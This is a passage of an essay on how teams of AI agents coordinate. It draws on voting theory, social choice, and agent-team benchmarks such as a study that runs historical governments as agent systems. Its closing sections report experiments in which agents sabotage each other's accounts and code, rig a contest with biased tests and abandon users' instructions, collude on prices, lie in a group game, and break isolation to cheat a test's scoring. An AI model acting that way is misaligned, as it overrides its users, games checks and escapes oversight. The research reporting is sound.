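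Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is one voter's chance of being right, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation. If p is 0.7 and ρ is 0.6, the majority errs 25% of the time, compared with 30% for a single voter. A correlation of 0.6 is about the average that Li and Hai measured between openly available language models from different families.

Shared errors do even more damage to a chain of gates. The earlier chain passed only 0.24% of bad work because five reviewers rarely made the same mistake by chance. If they share the same judgement in 60% of cases, the chain passes 18% of bad work. Even if they share it in only 5% of cases, the chain passes 1.7%, about seven times as much as the original. The Tang council of chief ministers would have weakened the review of edicts in this way.

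A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. Suppose the five reviewers judge good work independently, but 60% of bad work is deceptive in a way that makes them all give the same answer. Unanimous approval is then only about three times as likely for good work as for bad. Exactly four approvals are about 29 times as likely, because the dissenting vote rules out a single shared judgement. Li and Hai show more generally that unanimity can lose its value when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

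### When majorities contradict themselves

Voting on several connected questions can also cause problems for a group. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
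| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The defendant loses if the court decides the case by the votes on the premises, and wins if it counts only the votes on the conclusion. A team of agents could contradict itself in the same way if it voted separately on whether a patch fixes a bug, whether it is safe, and whether to release it.

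Replacing majority voting with some other rule doesn't fully solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent views that members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It decides each question from the members' answers to that question alone, and in the same way for all questions.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

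A group therefore has to give up at least one of them. Deciding by the premises gives up the third condition, because the group's answer on liability no longer depends on what the judges think about liability. A group that decides this way can reach a decision that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The premises are that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the cost is bearable. A majority accepts each premise, so deciding by the premises means buying the device. But each employee rejects a different premise and therefore opposes the purchase.

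List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other. This may happen when one underlying disagreement, such as how much risk to accept, explains all their answers.

The dilemma can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions restrict what it can consistently choose. The party has to remember those decisions and be willing either to overrule its current majority or to reopen one of them.

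### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being outvoted

The reviewers and judges in these models all want the right answer. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked which voting rule people would choose if their interests conflicted. They considered a person who doesn't yet know which decisions will come up and who expects two kinds of cost from any rule.

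External costs are the harm that a person suffers from decisions made by others. They are highest if any single member can act for the whole group. For example, if any resident of a town could order street repairs with public money, each would weigh the full benefit against a small share of the bill, and the town would repair too many streets. External costs fall as more people are required to agree, and reach zero when everyone must.

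Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. They rise with the number of members who must agree, steeply so near unanimity. When everyone must consent, each member can hold out for a large share of the benefit. The group can't ignore unreasonable demands and turn to somebody else, as it could if only some members had to agree.

The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. Suppose a group of ten needs k members to agree, with external costs of 12 × (10 − k) and decision costs of k².

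| Members who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 1 | 109 |
| 6 | 48 | 36 | 84 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Six is the best number here, but a simple majority has no special status. If the harm from being outvoted were a third larger, at 16 × (10 − k), the best number would be eight. Buchanan and Tullock therefore think a group should use different rules for different decisions, with stricter rules where a decision could seriously harm a member. They mention towns where changing the permitted use of a piece of land may require the consent of nearly all the neighbours.

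A unanimity rule lets people block group actions that would harm them, but it doesn't protect them when the group fails to act. Buchanan and Tullock count missed agreements as part of the cost of deciding, but an average over all members can hide a severe loss to a few. When southern senators blocked anti-lynching bills, Black Americans suffered most of the harm from inaction.

How easily AI agents reach agreement should depend largely on whom they work for. Copies of a model working for one owner have little reason to hold out against each other, so they may agree without much difficulty even under strict rules. Agents representing rival companies have the same reason to hold out as the companies themselves.

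### What a central authority can know

In a debate about central economic planning, Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can use knowledge that no one has in full. Experts can collect scientific knowledge centrally, but much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has spare room. Statistics sent to a central office lose these details because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make decisions that depend on local knowledge.

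AI agents can send a coordinator far more detail than a factory manager could send a ministry in 1945, which weakens the argument about statistics more than the argument about time. Suppose an agent working alone decides correctly 80% of the time. A coordinator with reports from every agent would always decide correctly if nothing changed, but each hour there is a 10% chance that a new development makes its decision wrong. If collecting and studying the reports takes two hours, the coordinator is right 81% of the time (0.9²), barely more often than the agent alone. If it takes three hours, the coordinator is right 73% of the time, less often than the agent alone.

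Local knowledge isn't enough either, because people also need to coordinate their decisions with everyone else's. Hayek thought people did much of this through prices. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and people who use it economise without needing to know why it is scarce. Charging for processor time on a shared computing cluster could similarly lead agents with less urgent jobs to wait. But a price reflects only what somebody has to pay for, so an agent couldn't learn from it that its work was about to break somebody else's program.

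### Dividing a job into parts

How much central control a job needs depends partly on how cleanly it can be divided. Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, illustrates the benefits of division with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

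If there is a 1% chance of interruption at each step, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 units, but each takes only about 10.6 steps, so he needs about 1,170 steps in total and works about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's rougher calculation gave about 4,000.) AI agents are similarly interrupted when they crash or run out of context, and they can lose less work by saving each part of a program once it passes its tests.

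Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. Over short periods, each part then behaves almost independently of the others. Suppose n agents share 100 hours of work equally, and each must also spend an hour with every agent whose part affects its own. If every part affects every other part, the job takes 100/n + (n − 1) hours. Ten agents finish fastest, in 19 hours, and 50 agents need 51. If each part affects only two others, the job takes 100/n + 2 hours, so 50 agents finish in four.

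The argument for hierarchy is strongest when the parts of a task depend closely on one another. In the first case, ten agents talking in pairs spend 90 agent-hours on coordination. If each spent an hour with a coordinator instead, the total would be only 20, including the coordinator's own time. A coordinator can also settle questions that no agent could answer from its own part alone, such as which units of measurement all the parts should use. But the agents may have to wait their turn. With 50 agents, the coordinator would need 50 hours, so a large group needs either several layers of coordinators or fewer links between the parts.

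A group can often reduce the links by deciding centrally how the parts should fit together and leaving the rest to the agents, but this works only if it can tell which links matter. Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon was a little too optimistic about this. Links that cut across the main divisions can have effects out of proportion to their size, which makes those effects hard to predict. For example, one shared setting in software can break dozens of otherwise separate modules.

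Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, report that recent experiments favour several agents for tasks that can run in parallel, involve exploration, or have distinct roles. A single agent may do better when a task depends on a long chain of reasoning or on keeping everything in one context. They also warn against giving a coordinator unlimited access to information and tools, because this recreates the single powerful system that dividing the work was meant to avoid.

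### Predictions for groups of AI agents

Experiments can test several predictions that follow from these models:

- **Gates:** Adding gates should reduce the number of finished tasks most when agents have few chances to resubmit and most of their first drafts are already good. It should pay off when bad work is common or very costly. A new reviewer with different training or extra evidence should catch more mistakes than another copy of the existing reviewer.
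- **Votes:** The first few voters should help the most, and a group of copies should stop improving sooner than a mixed group whose members are equally accurate. Researchers can estimate how much error the voters share by comparing the majority's accuracy with Condorcet's prediction.
- **Parallel work:** Adding agents should speed up a job only to a certain point, and that point should come earlier when the parts depend more on each other. Agreeing in advance how the parts will fit together should allow a larger group to work efficiently.

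The assumption most likely to fail is that agents make independent mistakes, since many share a model or have similar training. The assumption of fixed error rates is also doubtful, since reviewers may become careless and authors may learn what gets past them.

The models of review and voting also assume that everyone means the same thing by good work. The two agencies Simon studied in Milwaukee disagreed about what a playground was for. More reviewers or a larger committee could have shown which view was more popular, but not which was correct.

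## What happened when seven historical governments were run as AI agent systems?

In April 2026 Fei and colleagues published SocialSystemArena, a program that runs historical governments as teams of AI agents. They recreated every government described earlier except the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, gave each the same office tasks, and compared their results with those of a single agent. They concluded that the choice of government strongly affects how much work the agents complete, and that no government is best for every model and task. Some of the differences they found are probably real, but several of the paper's numbers mean less than they appear to.

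### Turning a government into software

Each government in the program has a specification with five parts:

- The *pattern* is the general route that work follows.
- The *agents* are copies of a language model. Each has a role, such as planner or gatekeeper, and a role prompt, which is a page of instructions describing its office and how to behave in it.
- The *stages* are the steps of the work, each assigned to one agent or to a group.
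- The *transitions* are the rules for where work goes next. After a gate, for example, "approve" sends it forward and "reject" sends it somewhere else.
- The *features* are extras that can go with any pattern, such as a monitor that watches the other agents and can warn them or force a decision.

Fei and colleagues used four patterns.

| Pattern | How work moves | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | From one agent to the next in a fixed order | Qin-Han China, Soviet Union, Mongol Empire |
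| Gated pipeline | In a fixed order, but some stages can reject it | Tang China, United States |
| Autonomous cluster | A coordinator hands it to several agents who work at the same time | Edo Japan |
| Consensus | One agent makes a proposal and others vote on it | Athens |

To turn a government into an agent system, the researchers first chose a principle they thought it embodied, such as central review for the Tang. They then used historical sources to work out how information flowed, matched offices to agent roles, and wrote the role prompts.

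This process leaves out much of how the original governments worked. The Athenian system has seven voters with assigned outlooks (one is a fiscal conservative, another a civil libertarian) who decide by majority. An auditor steps in only if the agent carrying out the decision raises a dispute. There is no lottery or rotation, and officials face no audit on leaving office. The Edo system has a monitor named after the *metsuke*, but no hostages. These omissions are sensible for software that writes emails, but they mean the scores don't measure how well the governments themselves worked.

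### One task in the Tang system

Suppose the task is to read a spreadsheet of expenses and write a summary. The main steps are:

1. The Secretariat agent drafts a plan. It sees its role prompt, the task and what has happened so far, a description of the available tools, and instructions about the format of its answer.
2. The Chancellery agent reads the plan and approves or rejects it. If it rejects the plan, the Secretariat agent has to revise it and submit it again.
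3. After approval, six agents named after the six ministries carry out the plan at the same time. The stage succeeds only if all six do.
4. The program marks the task as finished.

A route called the imperial override can also take a plan past the gate, much as an emperor could insist on an edict. A task that passes its first review takes about five steps. Each rejection adds two more, one for the new draft and one for the new review. The program stops after 32 steps, even if the task is unfinished.

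As in the historical Tang government, the Chancellery checks only the plan, not the work that follows. It could notice that a plan ignores half of the spreadsheet, but it would never see an arithmetic mistake in the finished summary.

### The scores

Fei and colleagues tested the models MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all the agents in a team used the same model. The tasks came from two benchmarks. PinchBench has 23 fairly short tasks, such as drafting an email, managing a calendar or looking something up on the web. ClaweBench has 104 longer tasks that require several steps and tools. Both give partial credit, and the table shows average scores in percent.

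| System | PinchBench: MiniMax | PinchBench: Kimi | PinchBench: Gemini | ClaweBench: MiniMax | ClaweBench: Kimi | ClaweBench: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han China | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 |
| Soviet Union | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | 55.5 | 23.6 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
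| Tang China | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| United States | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
| Edo Japan | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athens | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

On PinchBench, a different government came first with each model: the Tang with MiniMax, the Mongols with Kimi, and Edo Japan with Gemini. The Tang system came last with Gemini, and the single agent beat five of the seven governments with that model.

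The gap between the best and worst systems was much smaller on ClaweBench, at about 8 to 12 points depending on the model, compared with 57 to 61 on PinchBench. Fei and colleagues think that on longer tasks the model's ability to plan matters more than the structure around it.

The pipelines were the most consistent on these longer tasks. All three beat the single agent with all three models, by 1.7 to 8.2 points. No government always came first, but the Qin-Han system was a fairly safe choice because it was the only one to beat the single agent in every column of the table.

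Fei and colleagues expected longer pipelines to bring diminishing returns, and the shortest pipeline, Qin-Han, beat the longer Mongol one in five of the six columns. But Qin-Han was also the only one of the three pipelines with a monitor, modelled on the censors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the monitor from the effect of having fewer stages.

### Why the Tang system kept rejecting Kimi's plans

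With Kimi, the Tang system reached the 32-step limit on 18 of the 23 PinchBench tasks without approving anything. The Chancellery agent rejected some plans 15 times in a row, which used up 30 steps. Fei and colleagues call this a gate loop, which they say happens when a model can't meet the gate's criteria and keeps revising without improving.

Tasks took 26.7 steps on average, or about 614 altogether. The 18 tasks that ran out of steps account for 576 of them, so the other five averaged between seven and eight steps. The Chancellery agent must have approved those five after one or two rejections. This suggests that a few tasks were easy to get approved and the rest nearly impossible, because approvals would have been spread over all 15 rounds if every plan had the same small chance of passing at each review. In that case, allowing more rounds would hardly have helped.

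The loops probably wasted effort without making the results worse. Kimi working alone and the Tang system each scored zero on 18 tasks, and their average scores were almost identical. But the Tang system used about 89,000 tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), compared with about 4,000 for Kimi alone. The Chancellery agent may have been right to reject the plans. The same model wrote and reviewed them, so we can't tell whether Kimi was a poor planner or an unreasonable reviewer. Having MiniMax review Kimi's plans, and Kimi review MiniMax's, would help settle this.

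SocialSystemArena has a loop guard that forces an approval after a set number of rejections. In these runs, it must have been either off or set to a limit of at least 15. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same problem of stalled loops and recommends a maximum number of rounds followed by a fallback, such as asking a person or returning the best attempt with a warning. That is safer than a forced approval when the reviewer might have a good reason to object. The guide also warns of the opposite failure, in which a reviewer told only to check whether the work is good, without specific criteria, approves whatever it gets.

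### Can the share of gates predict the trouble?

Fei and colleagues define gate density as the number of gates divided by the number of stages. It is 1/6 (0.17) for the Tang system, 5/9 (0.56) for the American one, and zero for the rest. They call it a useful predictor of extra cost and the risk of loops.

Two systems are too few to establish this, and the loops occurred in the one with the lower density. The rule that rejected plans go back for revision made them possible. In the American system, a rejection at any of the five gates ends the task, so it can't loop however many gates it has. That rule is harsher than the real American system, where members of Congress can amend a bill and try again.

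The American system scored badly mostly because work had to pass every review in the chain, a problem that the theory of hierarchies predicts. With MiniMax, it scored zero on 12 of the 23 PinchBench tasks, and Fei and colleagues attribute these zeros to the review gates. If all five gates were equally strict, each would have needed to reject only about 14% of the work that reached it to stop that many tasks.

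Gate loops don't explain why the Tang system failed with Gemini either. It took 5.6 steps per task, slightly fewer than with MiniMax, so the Chancellery agent rarely rejected anything. The system scored zero on 15 tasks, compared with four for Gemini alone. Part of the reason may be that all six ministries had to succeed. If each ministry succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 53% of the time.

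### How reliable are the scores?

Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, government and benchmark only once, and scores on PinchBench vary a lot between runs. *Best Models for OpenClaw*, a leaderboard from PinchBench's maker, Kilo, gives Gemini 3 Pro 95.1% in its best run and 83.4% on average, though for one model the gap was only 0.7 points. In *OpenClaw-Skill* (2026), a small model scored 68.2% at best and 53.6% on average on a version of PinchBench with 123 tasks. Most runs will be closer to the average than the best run is, but the 4.5-point difference between the Tang and Edo systems with MiniMax is still weak evidence, as are most of the differences on ClaweBench. For comparison, *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), another study of how agents' connections affect their performance, ran each configuration five times.

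The larger gaps are harder to explain by chance. The paper's headline result is that the best and worst systems were more than 57 points apart within a single model. With MiniMax, however, the worst system was the single agent rather than a government, and the best and worst governments were 45 points apart. With Kimi, the gap was 59 points, but it would be 22 without the Mongol system. Gemini was the only model with a gap of more than 57 points between governments that didn't depend on one unusual result. There, Edo Japan beat the Tang by 61 points.

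The Kimi scores on PinchBench look especially doubtful. Every system except the Mongol one scored zero on 16 to 21 of the 23 tasks and got nearly full marks on the rest. A model that was merely weak would probably earn partial credit more often, and Kimi was the best of the three models on the longer tasks. Others got much higher PinchBench scores from Kimi K2.5 working alone than the 21.7% that Fei and colleagues recorded. SuanNi's *PinchBench Reveals Real‑World Performance of LLMs on OpenClaw Tasks* lists it at 93.4%, and OpenClaw Report put its average at 80.1% in March 2026. Those tests ran inside OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, while Fei and colleagues used their own software. A fault in that software's connection to Kimi would explain the pattern, though the paper doesn't report one.

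MiniMax M2.5's low score when working alone is consistent with SuanNi's ranking, which lists it at 35.5%. But an older MiniMax model scored 93.6% in the same ranking, so M2.5 may have had trouble with the tools rather than the tasks. If so, the governments may have done better with MiniMax partly because several agents had more chances than one to get past a technical problem.

Teams usually used more computing, too. With MiniMax, the Tang system used about 92,000 tokens per task and the single agent about 9,000. A fairer comparison would have let the single agent try ten times or think for longer. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) notes that studies of agent teams rarely hold total tokens equal, so part of the teams' gains comes from using more tokens. But extra tokens can't explain the success of the Edo system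 with Gemini, which scored 24 points more than the single agent while using slightly fewer tokens. That result is the strongest evidence in the study of the seven governments that dividing the work can help, and the test would be worth repeating.

Finally, Fei and colleagues say they varied only the governance specification, but that specification includes the role prompts, the number of agents (five to ten) and the extra features. Each system had its own prompts, so perhaps the Tang system did well with MiniMax because its planner had better instructions. Giving every government the same plain prompts ("write a plan", "check this plan") would show how much the structure contributes by itself.

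### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *independent*, in which agents work separately and the program joins their answers together without checking them
- *centralised*, in which a coordinator divides the work and combines the results
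- *decentralised*, in which agents debate with each other
- *hybrid*, which has a coordinator but also lets agents talk to each other

The tests covered 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how much better or worse the teams did relative to the single agent's score.

| Type of task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
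|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Common business activities | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

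On average, teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%). The structure of the task explains much of the variation. In financial research, separate agents could study news and regulation, company filings, and the effects on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were immediately visible, and only the third agent did anything useful. One would expect this difference from Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems.

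Talking also used up the token budget. A centralised team took almost 28 turns on average, compared with seven for a single agent, so with the same number of tokens the team had far fewer for each turn.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that mistakes caused. The failure rates differed far less. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, centralised teams 54%, and single agents 53%. A coordinator that checks the work seems to prevent most of the harm from splitting it up, but not to make the average team better than a single agent.

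Kim and colleagues' most reliable finding, according to their own statistical checks, is that teams help less when the single agent is already good, with a turning point at a single-agent score of about 45%. The results of Fei and colleagues don't follow this rule closely. On PinchBench, Kimi alone scored far below 45%, but only two of the seven governments beat it. On ClaweBench, Kimi alone scored 47.3%, and all seven beat it. The doubtful PinchBench scores could account for the first mismatch, and the extra tokens that teams used could account for the second. The 45% figure may also be specific to the benchmarks Kim and colleagues chose. For two of those benchmarks they used only 20 tasks, so those scores are uncertain by about 20 points either way.

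Both studies nevertheless found that the best structure depends on the task. Fei and colleagues propose building systems that change their own structure, using signals such as how often a gate approves work. Kim and colleagues provide some support for this, since their statistical model picked the best structure in 87% of held-out test cases. But the model was much worse at predicting actual scores on an unfamiliar kind of task, so a system that changes its own structure might choose badly on new kinds of task.

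### Working in a fixed order

In Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), teams of AI agents did better working one after another in a fixed order than working under a coordinator. She gave teams of 16 agents complicated business assignments, such as planning a change to a company's security system. The coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, who then worked at the same time. In the fixed order, each agent read the finished work of those before it and decided what to add. The fixed order scored 12 to 14% higher with each of the three models she tested this way. The two arrangements needed almost the same number of calls to the model, so extra computing is an unlikely explanation.

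Dochkina thinks the agents benefited from seeing what the others had done, whereas a coordinator could offer only a plan. This could also help explain why pipelines were consistent on ClaweBench, since agents in SocialSystemArena can see the task's history too. But a fixed order is slow, because the last of 16 agents has to wait for the other 15. AI models produced both the assignments and the scores in this study, so it is unclear whether people would have preferred the same work.

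### Does the power to send work back help?

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolates the effect of a gate by comparing teams that are otherwise identical. The teams wrote business reports about 43 laptops, and each had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. For each laptop, one team's manager could order up to two revisions, while the other team's manager could only comment.

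Teams without a manager who could reject work produced slightly better reports. Five AI models rated the usefulness of these reports at 4.72 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.62 for the other teams' reports, and also found them somewhat clearer. The teams whose managers could reject work used 51.5% more tokens.

The drafts show how this happened. Before any revision, the two kinds of team wrote reports that were statistically indistinguishable. When the manager demanded changes, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added cautious words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues interpret this as an agent trying to satisfy a superior without reconsidering its analysis. The added caution isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the original claims may have been too confident. Two people who compared reports on 20 of the laptops disagreed with each other and had no clear preference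 overall.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to reject work only when there is something definite to check. Their own experiment doesn't fully test this, because both kinds of team copied the laptops' specifications almost perfectly and the manager had no factual errors to catch. They rely partly on *OrgAgent* (2026), which organised agents like a company, with separate layers for governance, execution and compliance. That hierarchy outperformed flat teams at answering questions about texts, where a reviewer can easily check a short answer.

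Their conclusion may also apply to SocialSystemArena, where the Chancellery agent judged plans before anyone carried them out. A reviewer can check a finished summary against the original spreadsheet, but has little to verify in a plan to write one. Reviewing the ministries' finished work might therefore have caught more mistakes with fewer pointless rejections. Fei and colleagues did not try this, perhaps because it would have been less faithful to the Tang system.

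### Newer models and other reasons to divide the work

*PACE* (2026), a later review of the field, suggests that the large gains Fei and colleagues found with MiniMax are unusual. It collected 358 comparisons between agent teams and a single agent that answered once. The teams did better in only 37% of them and scored about 3 points lower on average. About half of the comparisons came from one study, but the average difference was still slightly negative when every study counted equally. In 114 comparisons that controlled the amount of thinking, the teams were about 1 point behind. One study in the review found that teams scored nearly 8 points higher when agents could use only 100 tokens for thinking, which cut the single agent off mid-reasoning. With 500 tokens or more, the single agent did at least as well.

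The models that Fei and colleagues tested are also out of date. By July 2026, Android Developers (2026) listed MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models in its own benchmark. On Kilo's leaderboard, which uses the same 23 PinchBench tasks, several newer models average over 90% when working alone. Kimi K2.6 averages 91.0%, more than any of the seven governments achieved, so a government has little room to improve results on tasks like these. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* announced a replacement for the original test, partly because at least one of its tasks had been almost impossible for most models.

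Harder tasks may again give teams an advantage, and there are reasons to divide work besides high scores. Fei and colleagues point out that an agent with all the information and all the power to act is a risk to privacy and difficult to oversee. But they did not measure these risks, or whether the people affected by a decision would accept it. A gate that does not improve the summary of a spreadsheet could still be worth having if it stops an agent from emailing the spreadsheet to the wrong person. To find out, researchers would need to include tasks in which some plans are harmful or the agents work for people who want different things.

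## How do AI agents organise themselves when nobody designs the rules?

Fei and colleagues decided in advance which agents would plan, review and vote. In other cases, agents have had little more than a task and a way to contact each other, and have worked out the rest themselves. People still wrote these agents' instructions and chose their tools, and how much freedom that left them varied.

### Dividing the work

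Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview built tools for themselves and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned specialities. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

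The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents found 3.2, but about half of the group's finds lay outside the core folders where the separate agents had to look. Without those finds, the group's rate falls to about 5 per million, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. A better test of the forum would let the separate agents search anywhere too. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so there is a good case for using both.

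The agents in the group also reviewed each other's findings, but only because the researchers told them to. A separate agent made the final decision on each finding.

In a harder test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told to form their own teams, and others were given a list of teams to form. In a third version, one agent was chief executive and the rest had to take assignments from it. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces. This is only weak evidence that a chief executive doesn't help, because we can't learn much about which structure is best from a task at which every group fails.

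The choice of model mattered more. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, and each change took effect only when someone merged it. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Only groups running Sonnet 5 often worked on the same files and still merged most changes.

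Anthropic describes the agents that kept to their own files as hardly working together. But these agents had also reduced the links between the parts of the job, which Simon's theory recommends as long as the parts still fit together at the end.

### When every agent has the same idea

The 18 agents that named their branches "mvp-game-loop" were all running the same model. Anthropic saw this conformity repeatedly. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to choose something impressive to make, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into the same failures, though they could have asked what the others were doing. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different developers,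 but still less than among people.

Identical behaviour can ruin a shared resource, though it does no harm when two stories have the same title. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. A fixed order of turns, like the one on Valencia's canals, would have made the repeated requests pointless.

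Being alike didn't make the agents cooperate reliably either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game built on the collective action problem, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

Agents cooperated more successfully when they were selling things. Three to eight agents with the same costs competed on price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed direct messaging, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

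Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, since fierce competition also drives sellers to the same price. Whether it is collusion depends on how far the price stays above cost. If the price stays high, somebody has to enforce a rule about the prices themselves, because closing the private channel is not enough.

### Deciding what to believe

Groups of agents also tended to settle on a wrong answer when only one member held the decisive fact, as in the experiment described at the start. Their discussions converged on what everyone already knew, as people's discussions often do.

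Agents can also be too trusting. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent used reports from four scouts to make decisions such as which route to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

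Making agents more sceptical in general would help them resist the liar but make them even less likely to listen to the one member with the decisive fact. People usually trust some sources more than others, and institutions help them do this. Courts, for instance, give less weight to witnesses who stand to gain from what they say.

AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a group chat, shows the same problem in a less controlled setting. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an outside observer's account of the project as it grew from four agents to 27. In one game, any agent might secretly be a saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent cited the message and its timestamp, but the group still came to doubt its own records. The agent that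 had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

In the same game, DeepSeek mistook the untidy spacing in GPT-5's program for a secret code, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

The game encouraged suspicion, so these stories don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary work. But they suggest that mixing models from different companies isn't enough to prevent conformity if the agents see each other's opinions before forming their own.

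### Conflicting orders

Anthropic also gave conflicting orders to three agents running the same model. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as another agent's.

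The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent locking the others out, or did not end. But agents running the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, also sometimes locked the others out before making peace.

In many of the truces, agents apologised in written notes, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent using the Rust language looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

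The contest ended the conflict, but the agents had no authority to settle it that way. Each user had asked for a particular language, and none had agreed to a contest. Asking a human at least returned the decision to somebody who might have the right to make it.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they shared the aim of cheating the scoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes how they organised themselves.

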